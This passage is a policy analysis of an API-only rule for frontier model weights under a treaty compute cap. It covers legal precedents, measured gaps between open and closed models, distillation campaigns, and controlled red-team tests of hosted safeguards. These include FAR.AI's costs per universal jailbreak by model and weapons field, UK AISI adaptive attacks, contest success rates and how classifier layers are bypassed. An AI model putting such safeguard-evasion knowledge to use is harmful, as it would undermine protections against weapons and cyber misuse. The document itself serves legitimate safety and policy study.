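Copies of the weights held by cloud partners would need a legal basis. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well as through Anthropic, and OpenAI's models run in Microsoft's data centres. A strict reading of the rule would shut these channels. It would also be close to unworkable, because Anthropic has trained its models largely on chips rented from Amazon and Google, so the weights have been in other companies' data centres for much of their existence. A sensible treaty would read the rule more loosely, counting approved data centres as part of the host and making each operator answerable for the copies inside. The drafts already include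 some of the oversight this would need. Scher and colleagues would require every large cluster to be registered and open to inspection within 120 days.

Copies on customers' premises are harder to reconcile with an API-only rule. Google sells a version of its cloud that runs Gemini on servers in the customer's own building, if necessary with no connection to the internet. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. The rule would forbid both arrangements unless it made exceptions. An exception for Los Alamos would be easy to justify because few places guard their secrets better, but other governments would ask for the same for their own laboratories. Model locking would help if it existed, because a customer could then hold a copy without being able to move it to other machines.

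The remaining change is that keeping weights private would become a legal duty instead of a company policy. After publishing GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI kept the weights of its new language models private for years. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August it released the weights of gpt-oss. Only its own policy had prevented it from doing so earlier. OpenAI didn't publish its best model, and there is no sign that it wants to. But a company may change its policy if its finances worsen or it gets a new owner, and a legal duty would bind the new owner too.

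The duty's value depends on how likely the developer is to change its mind. Suppose there is a 5% chance that M's developer would publish M while it was still ahead of every open model. On average, the rule then prevents 5% of the harm that publication would cause, less any harm that gets past the host's safeguards anyway. That reduction is modest, but it could still be worthwhile for a dangerous enough model, and the rule burdens the developer very little.

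Governments can also act against a hosted model without a treaty, as the 2026 order suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 showed. The treaty would oblige other countries to do the same.

### What changes for developers that publish

For a company that normally publishes its models, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, the rule would not affect models already on the internet or prevent the release of new ones under the cap. It would apply to any model above the cap that the company had finished but not yet released. The company would have to serve that model itself, which takes a great many chips if the model is popular, instead of leaving much of that expense to the people who download the weights. It would also lose the reach that comes from letting anybody build on its work. The obvious response is to publish before the deadline, and a long ratification period would encourage this. Miotti's draft,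 with its 30 to 60 days, leaves less time, though negotiations would give everyone plenty of warning. Governments could reduce the problem by applying the rule from the day they announce the talks, as tax authorities sometimes do with new taxes, but they would need domestic law to back it up. Even after a company had published a model, the agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop it from releasing a much improved version, because the 10^23 limit on post-training applies to a company's own old models too.

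### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest legal precedent, the US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), lasted four months. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chip exports, but it also created the first American export control on model weights, which covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with an exception for firms based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

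The rule controlled the weights but not ordinary use, so a customer in Brazil could still have used an American model over the internet but would have needed a licence to get a copy. To that extent, it resembled an API-only rule for most of the world.

The Bureau's rule treated publication in the opposite way to the API-only rule. It exempted open weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one. The Bureau reasoned that the benefits of open models currently outweighed the risks. The exemption for weaker closed models makes some sense, because controlling a file is pointless when people can download something better. Oddly, though, the combined exemptions meant that a developer needed permission to sell a guarded copy of its model to one bank in São Paulo but could post the same model on a public website without permission, so only commercial interest stopped a company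 from escaping the control by giving its model away.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the Bureau could also have raised or lowered the rule's threshold, as the EU's AI Office can with the compute threshold in European law. Any treaty would need a similar way to adjust its limits. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change limits immediately in an emergency, for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change.

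Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It objected that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Both objections were mainly about chips. The control on weights was never tested, so the episode shows more about whether such a rule can survive a change of government than about its effects. A treaty is only somewhat harder to drop. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large AI clusters to do so.

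A ban on publication would also raise a constitutional question that the Diffusion Rule avoided. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for restricting AI research. The United States treated cryptographic software as a weapon for export purposes for decades, until 1996. American law also makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. Scher and colleagues note that the courts have never settled whether the nuclear rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could hear it. If Congress forbade Meta to publish a file that Meta itself had made, Meta's lawyers would probably begin by arguing that the ban was unconstitutional.

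## Controlled tests of the safeguards on hosted models

The API-only rule would protect people from misuse of M only as well as the host's safeguards did. The formula for avoided misuse used assumed values for b, the share of misuse that gets past the safeguards. Several groups have attacked the safeguards on hosted models under controlled conditions, and their results give some idea of which values are plausible.

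### The layers between a user and the model

A host can stack several safeguards so that a harmful request has to get past all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released in July with a family of three models, describes one such stack in detail. The strongest of the three is Sol.

The first obstacle to misuse is the model's training. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, such as a customer asking Sol why an experiment with a dangerous virus keeps failing. On a test set of severe biology requests, Sol stayed within the safety policy 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than the earlier GPT-5.5 (95.8%), but it also refused far fewer harmless biology questions.

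If Sol starts to answer, a small program called an activation classifier reads the model's internal signals while the model writes. When the pattern looks dangerous, the text stops appearing on the customer's screen until a second check blocks the answer or lets it continue. A fast classifier also sends conversations about biology or hacking to a slower model, which OpenAI trained to compare each answer with its policy and block violations. On deliberately difficult examples, this filtering system caught 94.8% of biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases.

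OpenAI may also review, restrict or ban the account of a customer who repeatedly asks for dangerous help. A business whose app serves thousands of people can label each request with the end user it came from, so OpenAI can block one person without shutting down the app. Security professionals and biologists can apply for "trusted access", which loosens some filters once OpenAI has checked who they are. If somebody still gets past the safeguards, OpenAI reproduces the jailbreak and blocks it.

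Of these layers, only the trained refusals are part of the weights. If OpenAI published Sol, anyone who downloaded it could run it without the classifiers, and OpenAI would have no account to ban. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests. The company tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open models locally without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker would use them that way.

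The API-only rule would probably let the host offer fine-tuning, which creates a gap in the safeguards. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists fine-tuning through an API as a possible source of weaknesses that are difficult to fix. To preserve a model's trained refusals, the host might have to withhold fine-tuning or vet the customers who use it.

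Strict safeguards also get in the way of honest users. OpenAI estimates that its cyber safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It expects some of the people affected to be doing nothing wrong, and they can retry the request on a weaker model. Each company decides how much disruption to honest users it will accept, which helps explain why some hosts' safeguards are much easier to get past than others.

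### What a jailbreak cost in July 2026

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, compared hosts by trying the same attacks on each. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,500 ways. They drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose the other 500. They also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

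Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so each combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a field, and then on at least 12 of another 24. Timm and colleagues ran only the combinations that passed both rounds on the full 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak for that field if it got usable harmful answers to at least 75% of the 72 requests.

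The tests found no jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For xAI's Grok 4.5, they found 63 among the random combinations and 385 among the expert's 500. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, they found 18 and 231. API charges for the random search averaged $58 per jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI's plain-language summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok in the cyber field alone at $24.

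A real attacker needs only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a careful attacker with their tools would spend to find the first one and confirm that it works reliably:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
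| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Timm and colleagues calculated the $14,200 figure, a statistical lower bound, from the failure of every combination they tried. If a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that an attacker who searched in the same way would have to spend at least that much to find it. There may be no universal jailbreak, or an attacker with a different method may find one for much less.

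The biology column is the most encouraging part of the table, because even the two weak models resisted jailbreaks. But the automatic grader that decided which answers were harmful missed a third of the biology answers that human labellers had judged to be successful jailbreaks. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request might have scored only about 67% and so failed the 75% test. I doubt that explains the whole column, since the same grader missed 27% of such answers on explosives and still found plenty of jailbreaks there. It also found ten biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3, the previous version.

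The dollar figures cover only API charges, not the attacker's time, the work of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's, or the cost of replacing banned accounts. An ordinary criminal would therefore spend more than the table shows. A skilled one might spend less, because Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, not ones that adjust to the model's replies. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test.

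### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute uses adaptive attacks. Its staff pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 they had studied more than 30 advanced systems and had found a universal jailbreak for every one whose safeguards they tested.

The time testers needed to jailbreak a model ranged from minutes to hours. The Institute's testers took 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system for biological misuse, using a method already in circulation. Another leading system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new method. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk at the end of 2025, Xander Davies, who works on these tests, reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects (Davies, 2025). Times for the latest models from different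 companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and an expert's time is a poor guide to how long a beginner would need.

According to a summary published with the talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, a smaller difference than the 40-fold one between the Institute's two closed systems. By this measure, the choice of host matters more than whether the weights are open. But the measure covers only the period up to the first successful jailbreak, and much of the advantage of hosting comes afterwards, when the host can block the jailbreak and ban the account.

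The Institute and Gray Swan, a company that runs jailbreaking contests, also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. The improvements came from companies that put more effort into safeguards. Greater capability alone would therefore not make M safe to host.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the Institute found one for cyber misuse in every round of testing before the launch, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks kept working through long hacking tasks, with no apparent loss of the model's ability. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that the Institute reported, but the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

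GPT-5.5 also resisted everything in FAR.AI's test, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute built a universal cyber jailbreak for it in six hours, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. A configuration problem prevented them from checking OpenAI's fix. Claude Fable 5 held in FAR.AI's test too, but a reported jailbreak preceded the government order that suspended it in 2026.

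Adaptive attacks probably explain part of the difference between the two sets of results, and inside access explains some of the rest. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the Institute's testers read the filter's reasoning and see in real time which messages it flagged. Criminals have neither advantage, so "within hours" is probably much faster than they could manage, but it is a fair estimate for a hostile state with a spy inside the company.

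OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips or their equivalent. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of security tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking switched on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI added further protections it solved none. Fixing a known jailbreak evidently works, but the Institute kept finding new ones.

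OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of steps. If a filter misses one harmful message in five and judges each message independently, an attack that needs five harmful messages in a row gets through about once in 3,000 tries. Those odds don't apply to a universal jailbreak, because if it works on the first message, it also works on the rest.

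### Results from November 2026

OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since these tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets harmful help from each new model. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Google's model is still the easier one to get harmful help from, but a success in this test is a single harmful answer, which is much less than a universal jailbreak.

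An attacker who tries repeatedly is much more likely to succeed. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 25% of the time against Astra (2.9% per attempt) and 47% against Neon (6.2%). An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that skilled attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts, so Neon is roughly where the field was a year earlier. On the same assumption of independence, 100 attempts against Astra would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Whether an attacker can make 100 attempts depends on how quickly the host notices the account, which none of these tests measures.

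In the second half of November, Gray Swan ran a public contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to break a range of models. The entrants had all chosen to spend time attacking AI models, yet only 1,179 of them, or 26%, succeeded even once. Many of the others may have given up early, since people enter contests like this on a whim.

Those who succeeded did so an average of 133 times each. Jailbreaking seems to be a skill that most people lack but a minority can use repeatedly. Success rates also differed widely between models, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

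### Tests on models with public weights

In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI examined V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Attackers with little skill got past its built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested. A published jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged, and anyone using V4-Pro through an API could exploit it. A host can block a known jailbreak, but an API-only rule doesn't require it to.

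People who have a model's weights don't need a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers imitated a malicious downloader by training gpt-oss-120B to be as good as possible at biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was at most slightly ahead of other open models in biology. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing gpt-oss.

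This is a sensible test for open release, since it measures what the model can do without safeguards. But gpt-oss passed because it was fairly weak and because similar models were already public. M, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, would be less likely to pass.

Other researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported a training method whose protections held through hundreds of steps of harmful fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) then showed that small changes to the attacker's set-up could defeat such protections.

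Removing dangerous material from the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text with the material relevant to biological weapons filtered out. The models still lacked this knowledge after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, but they could use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering was also effective in open-weight protein models and did not reduce their other abilities, but might not withstand fine-tuning.

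None of this work would make M safe to release. M has already been trained, so its developer can't filter its training data, and a replacement trained on filtered data would break the cap if it used as much compute as M. Data filtering could make open models below the cap safer, though.

### What these figures say about hosting M

None of these tests measured harm. Timm and colleagues graded whether answers were specific and relevant enough to use, but didn't check whether they were correct or would help someone build a weapon. The tests also cover only a few subjects, mainly weapons and hacking. Companies defend those subjects best, so getting help with fraud or harassment would presumably be easier.

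Experts can break every host's safeguards, and it is fair to call hosting pointless when those safeguards are as weak as Google's were in July 2026. Jailbreaking Google's model cost a few hundred dollars in four fields out of five, about as much as stripping the refusals from the open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B. FAR.AI also points out that an attacker whom one company refuses can try the next. If several companies own models above the cap, an attacker has to pay only what it costs to jailbreak the least protected one.

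A jailbreak on a hosted model lasts only until the host blocks it. xAI got rid of the biology jailbreaks between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four fields. The objection that every system can be broken also proves less than it seems to, because safeguards that can be broken can still be useful, as door locks are.

On the opposite reading, a price in the thousands of dollars, plus the risk that the host notices, will stop most people. I find it more convincing that this would stop most misusers than that it would prevent most of the harm. Suppose 1,000 misusers want M's help. Of these, 900 are amateurs who would each spend up to $100, and 100 are organised groups who would each spend up to $20,000. At a price of $58, all of them go ahead, and b is 1. At $14,200, only the groups do, and b is 0.1. But if each group does 20 times as much harm as an amateur,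 the groups account for 2,000 of the 2,900 units of harm, so safeguards that stop nine misusers in ten prevent only 31% of the harm.

The numbers are invented, but they show why one value of b can't cover every case. For amateurs facing a host as careful as Anthropic or OpenAI, b is probably below the 0.2 in the earlier example, given how many contestants failed even when they didn't have to hide what they were doing. For a well-funded team with experts, b may be close to 1 whenever the team has a working jailbreak, and the Institute's results suggest that such a team could often have one. For anyone facing a careless host, b may also be close to 1, except perhaps in biology.

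Negotiators could address careless hosts by adding a minimum standard for safeguards to the API-only rule. FAR.AI has proposed one that would require a model to resist known, easily available jailbreaks in the five fields it tested. At least one company already uses each defence the standard calls for, so a host couldn't easily claim that it was impossible to meet. Inspectors could repeat the test for a few thousand dollars a model, which is cheap by the standards of arms control.

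A cap might also help the host of M over time. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards in their test to more than a year of repeated improvement. Companies now have to adapt those safeguards to a new, more capable model every few months. If M stayed on sale for years while the cap held back its successors, its host could keep improving the defences of one model. Attackers could study M for just as long, and Davies expects them to keep developing more sophisticated methods as defences improve. But the host has the advantage of seeing their attempts and learning from the failures, as long as it keeps paying people to review them.

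## Measurements of how long closed weights stay ahead

Keeping M's weights private prevents misuse only until somebody publishes an equally good model. This wait is L in the formula for avoided misuse. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, but their figures come from a market where anyone may train as large a model as they can pay for, which a working cap would change.

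### How big the gap is

The capability gap is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs equally well. To estimate it, Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. That date was four months earlier on average. An earlier analysis, covering 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

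The size of the gap depends a lot on what counts as "clearly better". Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it won at least 5% of the reruns. When they required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in April 2026, had not caught up with Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro by that stricter rule. It scored 151.6 on the index, while Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old, had 153.5.

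The gap averaged eight points. Closed models took more than eight months to gain that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which suggests that four months is a low estimate. Epoch AI gives two other reasons for thinking so. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise more for the public ones. The leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, although this matters less for a rule about models already on sale.

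Of the skills that matter for misuse, researchers have measured hacking best. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that suit someone like a data analyst to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April, matched a closed model five months older.

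AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore describes the best open model, and the runner-up was further behind on the harder test. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks, none with active defenders.

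AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed. It may not stay narrow, because GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before April 2026. That month, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI doesn't claim to know when open models will make the same jump. In October, GLM-5.3 was the best open model on an index of hacking tests and matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

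| Measurement | Period or model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, hacking | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

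Estimates of how far closed models are ahead depend heavily on the test, as the results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, show. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports that in May Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, and that ten weeks later Moonshot had a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. The newsletter post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, on which Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol 19 times and Claude Fable 5 12 times. But when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability, their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed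 models. Amodei's estimate, which was about cyber abilities, is therefore compatible with Moonshot's benchmark results.

A model that trails the best closed models can still do harm. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Open models are also cheap to run. At advertised prices, one of AISI's network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

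With a b of 0.2 and a 24-month period, hosting avoids 13% of the misuse if the gap is four months and 23% if it is seven. Both figures assume that M came out on the day the rule began. A closed model that was eight months old by then would probably already have an open equal in hacking, so the rule would delay nothing for that model. If these gaps hold, the rule gains time only for models released in about the last six months before the cap. The gaps could be different in biology. AISI warns against applying its cyber figures to other abilities, and a general index is weak evidence of how much a model helps with pathogens.

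### What a working cap changes

Under a working cap, nobody may train a new open model above the cap. An open model as capable as M would have to come from better algorithms and data, from training on M's outputs, or from over-cap weights published before the cap took effect.

The effect of a cap depends on its level. Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, so a cap of 10^24 would have forbidden both models. A cap of 10^25 would have allowed them. It would stop the companies with the biggest models from scaling up further, while open developers carried on much as before, at least until they reached the cap. They are already close to it, and DeepSeek roughly tripled its training compute in the sixteen months between V3 and V4-Pro.

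The time that better methods need to make up for missing compute follows from a short formula. If M took T operations, the cap is C, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, then a developer who obeys the cap can match M after

log(T / C) / log(g)

years. For M, at 10^26, and a cap of 10^24, T / C is 100.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Cap of 10^25 (tenfold gain needed) | Cap of 10^24 (hundredfold gain needed) |
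|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20 | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Almost every entry is longer than the gaps that Epoch AI and AISI measure today. With the same b and 24 months as before, a two-year wait raises the share of misuse avoided to 80%. So the API-only rule and a low cap strengthen each other, because the cap delays open-weight models as capable as M and the rule keeps M's own weights closed.

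#### How fast methods improve

Estimates of g are poor, and the answer is very sensitive to them. The figure of three times a year comes mainly from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered the first and largest stage of training in models from 2012 to 2023. Two later papers used other methods and got similar numbers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated about 3.5 by comparing models of different sizes within two families, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

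The estimate of 60× per year comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft treaty with the 10^24 cap. For a given level of ability, the post fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Averaging the lines with subjective weights gives 60×, while the median line gives 16×. MIRI expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

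In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses a 10-fold gain per year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Ho doesn't trust any of the numbers very much. Developers rarely publish their training compute, benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, and some fitted lines imply absurd gains, such as 30,000-fold in a year. A critic argued that the 2024 result might be nine times too high because it assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given time.

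Comparisons of actual models support the critic's last point. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored the same on Epoch AI's index as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older and had used about eight times as much compute. Kimi K2.5, released half a year after xAI's Grok 4, slightly outscored it with about one eighty-sixth of the compute, though Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative. Nobody thinks methods improve that fast. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and the Chinese companies may have had help from other companies' models. M's 10^26 operations are therefore a rough guide to how hard it is to match. If M's developer wasted half its compute, a model needs only a fiftyfold gain to equal M, and arrives sooner.

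A cap might itself slow the improvement. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in the first stage of training came from a few innovations that help more as compute grows. One is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ho explains that it beat the older LSTM design by a factor of 6 in one small experiment and by a factor of 26 in another thirty times larger. If progress has mostly come from using more compute to get such gains, a cap would prevent much of it. The MIT figures imply improvement of about 2.2 times a year, although they rest on experiments roughly 100,000 times smaller than the training runs they describe.

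Progress may not slow that much. Ho thinks better data explains a large part of past progress, since developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully prepared and often machine-written text, and ability kept rising in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Companies could also run any number of experiments below the cap. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict that research, which would make a row near the top of the table more plausible. M's developer could use M to do the research, which would make such a row less plausible.

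#### Weights that are already public

The figures in the table are for a developer who starts from nothing. But copies of the open-weight models above the cap, several dozen models if the cap is 10^24, would still be on thousands of disks, and the best would be only four to seven months behind the best closed models at the time. Someone who wanted an open model as capable as M would start with one of these and train it further.

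Scher and colleagues' limit on post-training is meant to prevent this. It is effective against big upgrades, but training a model on another model's answers takes very little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), people can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens of its output. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model of that size on 4 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10^20 operations, less than a tenth of the 10^22 at which the draft starts to require approval. Even 100 billion tokens would take only about 2 × 10^22, which needs approval but is well under the limit.

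If the weights of good models trained above the cap are already public and M's outputs are for sale, the wait for an open-weight model as capable as M could therefore be closer to today's gap between closed and open models than to the four years in the table.

### Rivals that train on a hosted model's answers

Developers of hosted models have complained about how competitors use the models' outputs. Just Security traces the complaints to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale, and Google reported similar attempts on Gemini. In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"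 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The most detailed official accusation of distillation is a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued on 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens in millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also allege that the companies spread their requests over many providers and a grey market of proxy services to avoid notice, and that distillation is the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement".

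Billions of tokens could matter, since 4 billion can be enough. The advisory doesn't establish how much the Chinese models gained from those tokens. Anthropic has separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures the role of distillation in China's AI industry as a whole.

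Reuters found evidence of distillation that doesn't depend on the accusers by reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training data for smaller Qwen models. An earlier Reuters review, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), found the same practice in military research. Because the researchers published this work openly, it is good evidence that distillation is common but weak evidence about secret campaigns.

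An American official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In July talks in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against cases that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. China's embassy had called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the dispute as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models.

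Both sides have obvious interests, so the technical evidence deserves more weight. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer reach similar general ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Narrow skills take less compute to copy. The student also falls short of the teacher. A Qwen model of nearly R1's size, trained on R1's answers, got 62% on a graduate-level science test, against 72% for R1, and a version about a fifth as large got 49%. Ho adds that a company still has to do a lot of its own trial-and-error training to get reliable reasoning. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which is hard to explain if their models' abilities came mostly from copying. The two people who spoke to Reuters are probably closer to the truth, though "one factor" could still be a large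 one.

If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of five, an open model equal to M in the worked example needs a 20-fold gain in efficiency instead of a 100-fold gain. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the wait drops from 4.2 years to 2.7. At 10-fold a year it drops from 2 years to 1.3, and at 60-fold from 1.1 years to about 0.7. These reductions are somewhat exaggerated, because some of the measured yearly gains already come from models that learned from other models.

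The same factor of five equals about eight months of progress at Ho's preferred rate. If Chinese developers do get a saving of that size, today's gap would be roughly a year without it, so a host that could stop distillation completely could add more to L than it would gain from perfect safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled models may not keep up as detection improves. But a host can't tell from one answer whether a customer will read it or train on it. Ho suggests that companies could reserve their strongest models for selected customers. That would probably work better than detection, but it would give up much of the advantage that API-only access has over sealing the model.

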